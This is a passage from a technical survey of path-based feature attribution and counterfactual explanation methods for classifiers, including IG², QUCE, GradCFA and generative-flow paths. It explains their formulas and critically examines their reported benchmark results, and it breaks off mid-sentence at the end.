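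The comparison may also be unfair to Latent Shift. Fontanella and colleagues used an autoencoder with no bottleneck, which doesn't force the image into a short code. Cohen and colleagues had found that long codes gave poor frames, so the autoencoder may have caused some of the failures. But the argument about the turning gradient applies to any autoencoder.

### From pixels to named attributes

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a simpler method called Counterfactual Attacks. It repeats the update

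z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

until the classifier reaches a target score, where G is the generator, η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to z. Each step can be decoded, so the user sees a smooth trajectory from the original to the counterfactual. There is no penalty on distance, and the method relies on the generator to keep the images realistic.

On MNIST, Goldwasser and Hooker used a small generative model with a 64-number code and a digit classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time. In one example, the classifier mistook a 6 for a 0. Along the trajectory, the stroke at the top left grew longer and the probability of a 6 rose with each frame. In other examples, a 4 became a 9 as its left prong curled over, and a 0 became an 8 as its middle narrowed. These changes are easy to interpret because they are changes in the shape of a stroke.

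Changes to a face are harder to describe by pixel, so for the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs the method reports named attributes instead. Goldwasser and Hooker trained classifiers for youth, attractiveness, gender and smiling, and a face generator called StyleGAN3. A separate predictor gₐ estimates each attribute, such as lipstick or facial hair, and the attribute's score is

φₐ = [gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)] / (range of the attribute)

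The predictors take little compute because they are logistic regressions on the latent codes of 10,000 images. In one counterfactual from the age classifier, a woman has whiter hair and less make-up. In scores averaged over 100 images, make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were prominent for youth, attractiveness and femininity. The evidence that the scores describe the images correctly comes from looking at examples.

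The formula for φₐ does not include the score of the classifier being explained, so φₐ measures how much the attribute changed between the two images, but not how much of the classifier's response the attribute accounts for.

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) deliberately biased a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to its output. They then made a Latent Shift counterfactual for the biased classifier and divided the change in the eyebrow classifier's output by the change in the biased classifier's output. For the image they show, this ratio was 0.97, compared with 0.01 for the unbiased classifier.

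The test clearly detects the planted bias. Because the biased score is a sum, every path attributes 29 per cent of the change (0.3 × 0.97) to the eyebrow output and 71 per cent to the smile output. The ratio of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that eyebrows caused 97 per cent of the change.

### Image generation in 2026

The early methods needed a generator trained for each kind of image, and they produced small frames. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses a pretrained model, Stable Diffusion 3, to produce face counterfactuals of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels without training the generator further. Like the diffusion method in the previous section, it steers the removal of noise towards the wanted class. It works on the image's latent code and penalizes distance from the original. In a timing test on small images, it took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 25 to 32 seconds for three of the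 four older methods.

In this line of work, "smooth" describes the classifier's gradient. Zeid and Bender train a smoothed copy of the classifier and follow its gradient, because the original's gradient is noisy and often leads to adversarial changes. When they followed the original gradient, 44 per cent of the counterfactuals that flipped the original classifier also flipped a smoothed copy. With the smoothed copy's gradient, the figure was 87 per cent. This comparison favours their method, because its counterfactuals are optimised to flip the same kind of model that checks the result.

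In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such measures can't distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial pattern that fools several models at once. They give more weight to the classifier's accuracy on real images after retraining it on the counterfactuals.

### Realism, score changes and causes

A convincing animation can support three different claims: that the frames look realistic, that the classifier's score changes across them, and that a named attribute caused the change. People have to judge realism, and Bender and colleagues list a blinded comparison of unselected images as future work.

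Running the original classifier on every decoded frame is an easy way to check whether the score changes. This check is important when a method uses a simplified copy of the classifier to guide its edits. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on photographs in which water jets revealed the class. They approximated it with a linear model in the latent space and moved codes along a direction that represented water jets. The linear model predicted that 444 of these edits would change the class, but only 109 of the decoded images changed the original classifier's prediction. For another direction, only 4 of 309 predicted changes passed all their checks.

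The claim about causes is much harder to establish, because attributes often change together. Suppose a generator's code has two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The amount of grey hair in its faces equals z₁, and the amount of wrinkles equals 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. An age classifier uses only grey hair, so its gradient points along z₁. A step of 1 in that direction raises grey hair by 1 and wrinkles by 0.8. The attribute scores are then 1 and 0.8, although the classifier ignores wrinkles.

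A path attribution with hair and wrinkles as its features would correctly assign zero to wrinkles, because the classifier's slope with respect to wrinkles is zero. But measuring that slope requires changing the wrinkles while keeping the hair the same. The toy generator can do this by moving z₂ alone, while a real generator requires first finding a direction that changes only one attribute.

When two attributes change together across frames, the classifier may use both, or the generator may link them. Goldwasser and Hooker encountered this problem with a linear age classifier in StyleGAN3's latent space. Its counterfactuals shortened a woman's hair and gave a man less facial hair and a hint of lipstick. Goldwasser and Hooker conclude that this classifier confuses age with gender, and their neural network produced better counterfactuals with the same generator. But the two methods also change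 the latent code in different ways, so the classifier may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Zeid and Bender report that high-resolution frames for a blond-hair classifier revealed blue eyes as a confounding attribute. That is possible, but Stable Diffusion has presumably also learned that blond hair and blue eyes go together, and it could have changed the eyes even if the classifier doesn't use them. Their other example is more convincing. They trained a classifier on photographs in which most blond people were women. For dark-haired men, the counterfactuals had more feminine faces but the same hair colour, and the prediction still changed to blond, so a change in hair colour can't have caused it.

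Correlations in the training labels also don't reliably predict how a counterfactual for one attribute will affect the classifier for another. In the 2023 study by Cohen and colleagues, being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the labels, but counterfactuals for one hardly affected the classifier for the other. Pointy noses and smiling showed the opposite pattern. The study's 40 classifiers differed only in their last layer, so some of the links between them may reflect shared features.

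### Changing one attribute at a time

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that unintended changes arise because methods ignore causal relations and spurious correlations. Two systems from autumn 2026 try to edit one attribute and check the result.

Bender and colleagues' system, DiDAE, uses a dictionary of directions in latent space, each ideally standing for one concept. It moves an image's latent code along one direction, up to the most extreme value found in a set of real images, and decodes the result. An edit counts as verified if the real classifier's prediction changes and the intended component has moved the right way when the new image is re-encoded. Of the 109 successful water-jet edits, 92 were verified.

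An edit can pass verification and still change more than the labelled feature. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, DiDAE found 40 verified flips along a direction labelled "tracks". Many of these edits redrew the whole scene and left an empty track, so the missing car could have mattered as much to the flip as the rails.

Retraining gives better evidence that the fireboat classifier relied on the water jet. After Bender and colleagues retrained it on edited images, its accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent on photographs without a jet, but only from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on those with one. If the classifier had relied on the jet, it should improve most on photographs without one.

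Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, argue that ordinary generators have difficulty changing one attribute without altering others because they learn broad statistical associations. Their model, RadCF, takes view position, sex, age and effusion as separate inputs. When they changed only the view position, separate classifiers recognised the new view in 99.6 per cent of images and the original sex in 94.8 per cent, but the original effusion status in only 72.6 per cent. Some of the effusion mismatches may be classifier errors. Such tests also cover only the attributes that researchers think to include.

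Goldwasser and Hooker note that one of their gender counterfactuals removed a person's hair below the ears, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so hair length had no score. Wavy hair is the nearest label, which is probably why it appears among the top attributes for gender.

### What the generator cannot draw

A generator can also hide an attribute that the classifier uses. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a latent number zⱼ is

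∂f/∂zⱼ = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ)

If the decoder can't change the pixels of a small marker, ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ is zero for those pixels. The marker then contributes nothing to the direction of movement, however strongly the classifier responds to it, and it looks the same in every frame.

Generators often reproduce or change some image features poorly. StyleGAN3 altered the profile, eyes or hair of some faces before Counterfactual Attacks had made any change. Cohen and colleagues' 2023 study also tested bird classifiers with a generator trained on a broad collection of photographs, but the generator did not change the birds' features easily.

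No one knows what the correct counterfactual of a real scan looks like, so researchers sometimes plant a feature to create a known answer. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* added a black dot with a radius of nine pixels to the centre of 90 per cent of the X-rays that showed disease. A planted dot also makes it easy to test whether an autoencoder fails to reproduce some features. If the dot is missing from the reconstructed X-ray, the frames can't show whether the classifier relies on it.

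## Paths traced by the search for a counterfactual

A search that changes the input directly, without a generator, can alter any pixel, including those of a marker that a generator can't draw. Such searches usually follow the model's gradients in many small steps until the prediction changes. Some attribution methods store the intermediate inputs and use them as the path, so the model being explained determines both the counterfactual and the path to it.

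Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) took this approach in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* because IG requires a baseline. Their method, AGI, searches for an adversarial example of another class by steepest descent and accumulates the gradients along the path. Because a dataset may have many other classes, AGI averages the results over several chosen at random (*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024).

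### How IG² builds its path

The search in Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, heads towards a real example of another class. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a real input xʳ from another class as the reference.
2. Measure the distance D(x) = ‖h(x) − h(xʳ)‖, where h is the model's hidden representation, normally the activations in the layer just before the output.
3. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the input, and move the input a fixed distance η in the direction that reduces D fastest.
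4. Store the new input and repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.
5. Integrate the gradient of the original class's score along the stored inputs.

Zhuo and Ge call the last stored input GradCF and use it as the baseline. In one of their examples, the explained image shows a Doberman and the reference image shows a gorilla. The search uses only the gorilla image's hidden representation as a target, so the gorilla's pixels never enter the path.

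The attribution of pixel i is

φᵢ ≈ Σⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(xⱼ) · (∂D/∂xᵢ)(xⱼ) · η/Wⱼ

where f is the score of the original class, xⱼ is the jth stored input and Wⱼ is the length of the gradient of D at that input. The product of two gradients gives the method its name. In ordinary IG, the second factor is the fixed difference between the input and the baseline. In IG², a pixel gets a large credit from a step only if it strongly affects both the class score and the distance to the reference.

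Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit with wafer maps, which show the defects on silicon wafers. The plain difference between a wafer map and its GradCF highlighted the defects but also many irrelevant pixels. Multiplying this difference by the gradient of the class score removed much of the noise.

### Saturation

A path is saturated where the score barely changes along it. By completeness, the credits from such a stretch sum to nearly zero, but individual pixels can still receive large positive and negative credits that cancel out in the sum and appear as noise in the heatmap. A straight line can stay saturated for most of its length, as with the brightened photographs in the first section, whereas IG² moves in directions that should lower the original class's score quickly.

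Zhuo and Ge plotted the score along the path, averaged over 100 examples from each of three datasets. The score left the saturated region sooner on the search path than on a straight line or the path of Guided IG, as expected, since the search is designed to move away from the original class. An adversarial attack would also lower the score quickly, so a quick drop is not evidence that the credits are more faithful.

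Zhuo and Ge give a toy example that shows a further problem with the straight line. The score is max(x₁, x₂ − 1), the input is (3, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). On the straight line, x₂ − 1 is always smaller than x₁, so x₂ gets no credit. If the score is used as the representation, the search first lowers x₁ to 2, where the two terms are equal, and then lowers x₁ and x₂ in turn until it reaches (0, 1). This gives x₂ some credit, which Zhuo and Ge consider more reasonable.

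But the second part of this path runs along a kink, where the slopes don't exist. The formula credits every small step as if it lowered the score by the full step length, although the score falls by that much only once both terms have fallen. The credits therefore sum to about 5, while the score falls by only 3, and smaller steps don't remove the difference. Integrating exactly along each step restores the correct total, but then the credit for x₁ can be anything from 1 to 3, depending on where the steps land.

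### Benchmarks and the ablation

Zhuo and Ge compared IG² with six other methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This table shows four of those methods. The first column shows how well the credits separate pixels inside a human-marked object from those outside it, with 1 being perfect.

| Method | Marked object | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
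|---|---|---|---|
| IG from black | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Guided IG | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| IG from real images of other classes | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.747 | 0.561 | 0.274 |
| IG² | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

IG² had a smaller lead on other tasks. For a classifier of written questions, it scored 0.942 on insertion, compared with 0.940 for IG from real examples. On wafer maps, DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did better than IG² on deletion (0.029 against 0.036, where lower is better) and at finding the marked defects (0.863 against 0.849).

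To separate the effect of the path from that of the endpoint, Zhuo and Ge combined different paths and baselines on the wafer maps:

| Path | Baseline | Marked defect | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Real wafer maps | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | GradCF | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
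| Search path | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Almost all of the improvement in finding defects comes from changing the endpoint. With a straight path, replacing the black image with GradCF raises the result by 0.113, and following the search path instead adds only 0.004. The path contributes much more in the insertion test, where it accounts for 0.056 of the 0.069 gain.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for IG². The paper tests three classifiers on each of three image datasets and scores each method by its insertion result minus its deletion result, so higher is better. IG² beat IG from a black image with every classifier on ImageNet and on photographs of pets. On photographs of flowers it did much worse than IG, scoring 0.019, 0.219 and 0.082 against IG's 0.177, 0.318 and 0.255. AGI beat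 IG in only two of the nine comparisons. Kim and colleagues' own method, whose path does not depend on the model, beat IG² in all nine.

The settings may have put IG² at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues used 201 steps of length 0.02, the step length that Zhuo and Ge chose for wafer maps with pixel values between 0 and 1. For ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge used steps of length 1,024 on pixel values between 0 and 255, or about 4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Kim and colleagues' pixel values also ran from 0 to 1, their entire path was about as long as one of Zhuo and Ge's ImageNet steps.

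Zhuo and Ge's ImageNet settings, by contrast, produce an oddly long path. Its 500 steps have a total length of 512,000, almost four times the distance between an all-black and an all-white image of the same size. The path must therefore double back or leave the range of valid pixel values, and the published algorithm does not prevent either.

### What changes the result

IG² attributions depend on the class of the reference, and less on which example of that class is used. Zhuo and Ge compared references from classes that the model considered likely with references from random classes. When an image contained a distracting object, such as the person playing a saxophone, attributions agreed better with the marked object if the reference came from a likely class (0.905 against 0.864). On plain backgrounds, references from random classes gave better agreement (0.781 against 0.755).

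The IG² paper suggests choosing the type of reference to suit the image. This could improve benchmark results, but it also lets an analyst adjust the explanation until it highlights the expected object. By default, IG² averages over references from many classes, typically about ten. This is slow, with an ImageNet explanation taking 108 seconds on average, compared with 8 for IG.

In the question classifier, the attributions depend on which class the reference comes from. One question asks for the name of the Protestant revolt against the Pope, and the model correctly classifies it as asking for an entity. IG gives the most credit to "what" and "against". IG² gives high credit to "revolt" with nearly every reference from another class, but it highlights "name" only with some of them. It does not highlight "name" when the reference asks about a person or a place, probably because such questions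 can also ask for names. Each reference therefore gives a sensible explanation of why the model chose "entity" over one particular class, and averaging the attributions hides the differences between these explanations.

Using a different hidden layer changed IG² only slightly on wafer maps, but in principle the representation can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has two hidden activations equal to its input features, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score x₁x₂. The search goes from (1, 1) towards a reference at (0, 0). In very small steps it follows the diagonal, and each feature gets 1/2. If the first activation is multiplied by 3 and the output is divided by 3, the score stays the same for every input, but the first activation dominates the distance, so the search lowers x₁ much faster. The credits become 0.9 and 0.1, while IG between the same endpoints still gives 1/2 to each.

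Two models that always return the same score can thus get different explanations. Zhuo and Ge therefore count two networks as equivalent only if their hidden representations also match. They make the same change to the symmetry requirement, which says that interchangeable features should get equal credit. Kim and colleagues point out that methods such as AGI and IG² do not automatically preserve symmetry.

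Heatmaps made with small steps missed parts of the object, and larger steps covered more of it but added noise. Zhuo and Ge call a heatmap "complete" when it covers the whole object, which is unrelated to whether the credits sum to the score difference. The number of steps made little difference once the distance stopped falling.

### When the distance itself is the score

IG² uses the hidden representation to choose the path but explains the class score. One could instead explain the change in the representation, using its squared distance from the reference's representation, E(x) = ‖h(x) − h(xʳ)‖², as the score. The credits would then show which features brought the input's representation closer to the reference's.

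Let gᵢ be the slope of E in feature i. A descent step of length η changes that feature by

Δxᵢ = −η · gᵢ/‖g‖

For a small step, the feature's credit is its slope times its change:

gᵢ · Δxᵢ = −η · gᵢ²/‖g‖

Each feature's share of the reduction in distance is gᵢ² divided by the sum of the squares for all features. A square can't be negative, so every feature either reduces the distance or gets zero. Adding up many small steps doesn't change the sign, so no feature can appear to oppose the change.

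This holds even for a feature whose overall change is counterproductive on its own. Take a model with hidden activations x₁ + x₂ and x₂, an input at (4, −1) and a reference at (0, 0). The squared distance is 10 at the start and 0 at the end. Changing x₂ alone from −1 to 0 would raise it to 16. The two paths divide the change as follows:

| Path | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
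| Straight line | −12 | +2 | −10 |
| Descent in very small steps | −8.33 | −1.67 | −10 |

On the straight line, x₂ opposes the change. On the descent path, x₂ first moves further below zero and later returns, always in a direction that reduces the distance at that point. Both sets of credits are complete, but only those from the straight line show that the features conflict.

IG² can give credits of either sign because the class score and the distance have different gradients. That advantage disappears if a model's single output serves as both the score and the representation, because the two gradients are then parallel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes IDGI, which can have a similar effect on paths that don't follow the gradient. IDGI keeps only the part of each step that lies along the gradient and discards the rest as noise, so all credits within a single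 step have the same sign.

### QUCE and the uncertainty of a path

The search in IG² has no term that keeps the intermediate inputs realistic. Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues (2024), in *QUCE*, add one for tabular data. Their search starts at the original input x and minimises

−λ₁ log F(xᶜ) + (λ₂/2)‖xᶜ − x‖² + λ₃ V(xᶜ)

Here xᶜ is the current version of the input, F is the probability of the target class, and the λs are weights. V is the loss of a variational autoencoder trained on the same data, and is high for inputs unlike the training examples. The three terms favor a changed prediction, a small change to the input and a realistic result.

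QUCE stores every update and computes IG along each short segment:

φᵢ = Σₖ (xₖ₊₁,ᵢ − xₖ,ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(xₖ + α(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)) dα

With exact integrals, the credits sum to the change in probability. This version of the formula comes from the paper's appendix. The version in the main text also multiplies the integral by the overall change in the input, which would count the movement twice and violate completeness.

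The experiments covered five sets of synthetic cancer records, regional COVID infection rates in the UK and the Wisconsin breast cancer data. For each dataset, Duell and colleagues measured the average autoencoder loss along the path for 100 training and 100 test cases. QUCE's paths had a much lower loss than AGI's, for instance 0.91 against 1.83 on the breast cancer test records. But QUCE minimises this loss during the search, so the comparison favours it.

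The comparison with a straight line to the same counterfactual is more informative. The search path had a lower loss in 10 of 14 cases, tied in three and was worse in one. The largest difference was 0.06. As with the wafer maps, finding a good endpoint mattered much more than the route to it. Duell and colleagues acknowledge that departing from a straight line may not always be necessary.

There is also little evidence that QUCE's credits are more faithful. Its deletion score averaged 0.645 over the seven datasets, against 0.648 for DiCE, a popular program for finding diverse counterfactuals, and 0.651 for AGI. QUCE had the best score outright on only three datasets.

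QUCE also reports an uncertainty for each feature's attribution. It passes the counterfactual through the autoencoder and records the size of each feature's reconstruction error, εᵢ. It then computes path attributions from the counterfactual to two other points, one with every feature raised by its error and one with every feature lowered by the same amount. If the autoencoder reproduces the counterfactual well, both sets of attributions are close to zero.

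These numbers are a useful warning that the counterfactual may be unusual, but they are not a margin of error for the original credits, because they don't measure how much the credits would change with another seed, path or counterfactual. The two points are also somewhat artificial, because a real reconstruction usually has some features too high and others too low.

QUCE can average over several counterfactuals, but the reported experiments used one path per case, found with the Adam optimiser. Duell and colleagues argue that Adam's steps become denser near the end of the path, where the inputs are more reliable, and that this makes the average gradient more reliable too. But a path integral weights each gradient by the distance moved, so many small steps close together make the estimate of the integral more accurate without giving that part of the path more influence.

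### GradCFA and slopes without steps

Dense steps do get more influence when a method averages the gradients without regard to distance. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, do this while searching for a set of counterfactuals. The search rewards the wanted class, small changes, few changed features, similarity to real data and diversity within the set. For a single counterfactual, the importance of feature i is

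Attrᵢ = |(1/T) Σₜ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ₜ)|

where x′ₜ is the candidate at step t and T is the number of steps. With several counterfactuals, the absolute value becomes the length of a vector with one entry for each.

These scores can't satisfy completeness in general, because the formula leaves out how far each feature moved. In the loan example from the first section, suppose the score rises by a steady 0.01 per thousand of income and falls by a steady 0.0475 per thousand of debt. Path attribution then assigns 0.06 to the 6,000 increase in income and 0.19 to the 4,000 decrease in debt, which sum to the full increase of 0.25. GradCFA gives 0.01 and 0.0475, and would give the same numbers if the debt had not changed. These numbers describe the typical slope of the score, which is useful for some purposes, but they don't divide the change in the score between the features.

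GradCFA starts each search from random noise instead of the original application, so even with the missing movements put back, the credits would sum to the score difference between the noise and the counterfactual. It also adds fresh noise and restarts when a search gets stuck, and the score can jump each time.

Taking magnitudes also removes the direction. In an example from a credit approval dataset, all five counterfactuals change "prior default" from 0 to 1, and this is also the most important feature. Someone who saw only the importance chart would probably assume that a default had counted against the applicant. In these cases the model treated a default as favorable, which Sanderson and colleagues call counterintuitive. A signed attribution could have shown this problem directly.

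Four of the five counterfactuals also change the applicant from unemployed to employed. Sanderson and colleagues describe this change as significant, but employment is listed eleventh of 14 features in a table that appears to run from most to least important. The mismatch may arise because a feature with a shallow slope can still contribute a lot if its value changes a lot.

The rankings have some predictive value. Sanderson and colleagues repeated the search with one feature fixed at a time, using the credit data, a dataset of obesity levels and fetal heart rate recordings. In the credit data, the model gave the wanted class an average probability of 0.78 when every feature could change. This fell to 0.37 with prior default fixed and 0.54 with income fixed, but was still 0.77 with debt fixed, the feature ranked last. In the obesity data, fixing weight lowered the average probability to 0.18.

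This intervention shows that the top features matter for finding a counterfactual. But SHAP gave the same top feature as the search on each of the three datasets, so the search may not be needed to identify it. The test also can't show whether the sizes or directions of the scores are correct.

### When the model chooses its own path

The main objection to all these methods is that following the model's gradients can lead to adversarial inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation could score zero for "elephant" and so meet the usual condition for a baseline. Traces of the altered picture could then appear in the attribution for an elephant.

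Zhuo and Ge reply that GradCF is not an adversarial example because they do not limit the size of the change, and they describe it as close to the real data of the other class. But they acknowledge that their optimisation otherwise follows a standard adversarial attack. Removing the limit does not make the result realistic. An image can have nearly the same hidden representation as a gorilla without looking like one, which is why the methods in the previous section search in a generator's latent space instead.

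Zhuo and Ge's best evidence against the objection comes from handwritten digits. For an image of a 5, IG² highlighted the areas that distinguish it from a 3, a 6 or a 9. When they filled in those areas, the classifier predicted the corresponding digit. Removing the upper right part of the 5, which IG from real digits had emphasised, did not change the prediction. These edits test the explanation independently of the search path, but only for one image and three target digits.

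Others see the adversarial path as an advantage. According to *ABE* (2025), AGI's path shows how the model's decision changes under adversarial perturbations. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) argues that an adversarial example is a natural baseline for a particular model and removes the ambiguity of choosing one for each task. If a faint pattern flips the prediction, the model responds to that pattern, whether or not people can see it.

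This is a good reason to use such paths to look for weaknesses in a model, but a weaker reason to use them to explain an ordinary prediction, because the model's response to an adversarial pattern may have little to do with why it recognised the dog in the photograph. The baseline is also less certain than the argument suggests, because changing the target class, step size or stopping point changes the adversarial example. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that Pan and colleagues themselves regarded the path as neither unique nor necessarily sufficient.

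A second, separately trained classifier can be run on the stored inputs as a check. If only the original classifier's output changes along the path, the path may still reveal a weakness in that classifier, but it's a poor basis for explaining the prediction to someone else. Agreement between the two is less conclusive because, as Bender and colleagues noted (see the previous section), an adversarial pattern can fool several models at once.

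Comparing explanations of two models is harder still, because the search follows a separate path for each model. The attributions may differ because the models score inputs differently, or only because the searches visited different inputs. Computing both models' attributions along both paths would separate these two causes.

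## Paths learned by generative flow models, and a test of whether they help

A path that follows a classifier's gradients differs between classifiers, but a generative model trained only on images can supply the same path for all of them. In *Axiomatic On-Manifold Shapley via Optimal Generative Flows*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a flow model, which turns random noise into an image through many small changes. They run the flow backwards from a photograph and use the resulting noise image as the baseline. The attribution then divides up the change in score from the noise image to the photograph, rather than from one class to another.

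The paper, which first appeared in March 2026, treats choosing a path and dividing credit along it as separate problems. The flow model determines the path without using the classifier, and the classifier's gradients determine how the credit is divided.

### Why a fixed path leaves only one division

Call the rate at which feature i changes the score at position t its trace:

hᵢ(t) = (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

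The proof in the revised version of the paper rests on four assumptions:

1. A feature's credit depends only on its own trace.
2. A feature whose trace is zero everywhere gets no credit.
3. The credits sum to the score difference.
4. For each feature, some other score g has the same trace for that feature and zero traces for all the others.

The other features get no credit under g, so feature i gets credit for the whole change in g. By the chain rule, that change is the integral of hᵢ. Feature i has the same trace under f, so its credit under f must be the same integral, which is the path integral from the first section.

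For the toy score x₁x₂² on the diagonal, the trace of x₁ is t². The score x₁³/3 has the same trace for x₁ and a trace of zero for x₂, and it rises by 1/3, so x₁ must get 1/3. x₂ must get 2/3 by the same argument, using the score 2x₂³/3.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 and violates this assumption, because it uses the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are not on the diagonal. Anyone who prefers the Shapley value can reject the assumption. The fourth assumption can also fail. If a path crosses itself, g must have the same slopes both times the path passes through the crossing point, and Zhang and colleagues note that a suitable g may then not exist.

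### From a photograph back to noise

The theorem doesn't help with choosing the path, so Zhang and colleagues turn to optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Of the many flows that can turn a distribution of noise images into the distribution of real photographs, they look for the one with the least kinetic action, which is the average squared speed of the moving images. Under standard conditions there is only one such flow, so they call its paths canonical.

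Finding this flow exactly is impractical for photographs, so they approximate it with Rectified Flow. The method pairs random noise images with random photographs and draws a straight line between the images in each pair. A network then learns to predict the direction of travel, given the current image and the time. Where lines cross, the network can only learn an average of their directions.

Suppose one line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and another from (0, 1) to (1, 0). They meet in the middle, where the average direction points to the right. With a small cloud of points around each endpoint, the learned paths approach each other and turn away near the middle, so the path from (0, 0) ends near (1, 0) and the path from (0, 1) ends near (1, 1). A second round of training, called Reflow, uses the pairs that the first flow connects. Lines between these pairs cross less, so the new paths are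 straighter.

In a test with ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions, for which the optimal flow is known, the action was 22 per cent above the minimum after the first round. The second round reduced this excess to 0.2 per cent, and a third did not reduce it further.

To explain a photograph x, the method takes four steps:

1. Follow the learned directions backwards from x to get a noise image x₀.
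2. Run the flow forwards from x₀ and store the images at K equal time steps.
3. Replace the last stored image with x, because numerical errors can make the flow miss it slightly.
4. At each step, multiply the classifier's gradient by the change in the image, and add up the results for each pixel.

Zhang and colleagues checked completeness on 100 bird photographs of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Steps | Average completeness error |
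|---|---|
| 10 | 19.30% |
| 20 | 11.65% |
| 50 | 5.34% |
| 100 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 1.34% |

The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, as expected when each step uses the gradient at its start. In a separate test with an additive score, using the gradient at the middle of each step made the error inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, with the same number of gradient computations. Most of the experiments use 50 steps, so an error of about 5 per cent is probably typical.

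### Agreement across seeds

Two flows trained with different random seeds can give different attributions for the same photograph. Zhang and colleagues compared three seeds on 50 images:

| | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of pixel credits | 0.662 | 0.882 |
| Visual similarity of the maps (1 = identical) | 0.716 | 0.911 |
| Kinetic action | 3,179 | 3,007 |

The second round clearly made the maps more stable. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to straighter paths, but the second-round flows may instead have traced each photograph back to more similar noise images, which serve as the baselines. If two flows trace a photograph back to different baselines, the attributions differ even when both paths are perfectly straight.

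The flow also introduced this instability. IG from a black image uses no generator or seed, so it gives the same map every time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the error in a feature's credit is at most a constant times the largest error in the learned directions. The constant contains e^L, where L is the fastest rate at which the flow's velocity can vary with position. For L = 10, e^L is about 22,000, so the bound can be far too loose to be useful. The bound also doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous. In their experiment, the attributions approached those of the final flow as training progressed (median correlation above 0.95 between the two errors). This shows that the attributions converge, but they could converge to a poor explanation.

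None of these results show that the more stable maps are more faithful. The stability figures come from two-round flows on bird images, while the main deletion tests used one-round flows on other images.

### Small differences and large standard deviations

The deletion tests replaced the top-ranked pixels with zeros or with blurred values, and lower scores are better. The table gives means and standard deviations for small photographs from CIFAR-10 and for faces:

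| Method | CIFAR-10, zeros | CIFAR-10, blur | Faces, zeros | Faces, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.670 ± 0.965 | 1.931 ± 1.105 | 0.188 ± 0.304 | 1.108 ± 0.662 |
| Diffusion path | 0.444 ± 0.940 | 1.360 ± 1.143 | 0.175 ± 0.321 | 0.897 ± 0.579 |
| Flow path | 0.456 ± 0.967 | 1.311 ± 1.177 | 0.184 ± 0.320 | 0.926 ± 0.587 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.525 ± 0.923 | 1.216 ± 1.202 | 0.216 ± 0.356 | 0.631 ± 0.483 |
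| Guided backpropagation | 0.966 ± 0.978 | 1.627 ± 1.064 | 0.222 ± 0.313 | 0.475 ± 0.434 |

With blurring on CIFAR-10, the flow path beats the diffusion path by 0.049, but both standard deviations exceed 1.1. If the scores were independent, it would take about 4,300 images per method to distinguish such a difference from chance. The flow path's advantage over IG in the same column is 0.62, which would take only a few dozen images to detect. So it probably does improve on IG there, but it may not improve on the diffusion path. Because every method explained the same images, the average difference per image, with its margin of error, would be more informative than the standard deviations.

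SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the photograph and needs no path, beat the flow on both datasets when the test used blurring. Guided backpropagation had the best result for blurred faces even though its maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, which is a good reason to distrust the test.

The March version relied more on a measure called Flow Consistency Error. On faces, the error was 1.78 for the flow path and 280,000 for the diffusion path, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that their path stays close to real images. But the measure compares a path with the directions the flow itself learned, so the flow's own path is bound to have the lower error. The revised version acknowledges this and adds that there is no proof that the path stays among realistic images.

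### A baseline plus a deviation

In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger tested whether such paths help at all. They start by writing any path from a baseline x₀ to an input x as a straight line plus a deviation:

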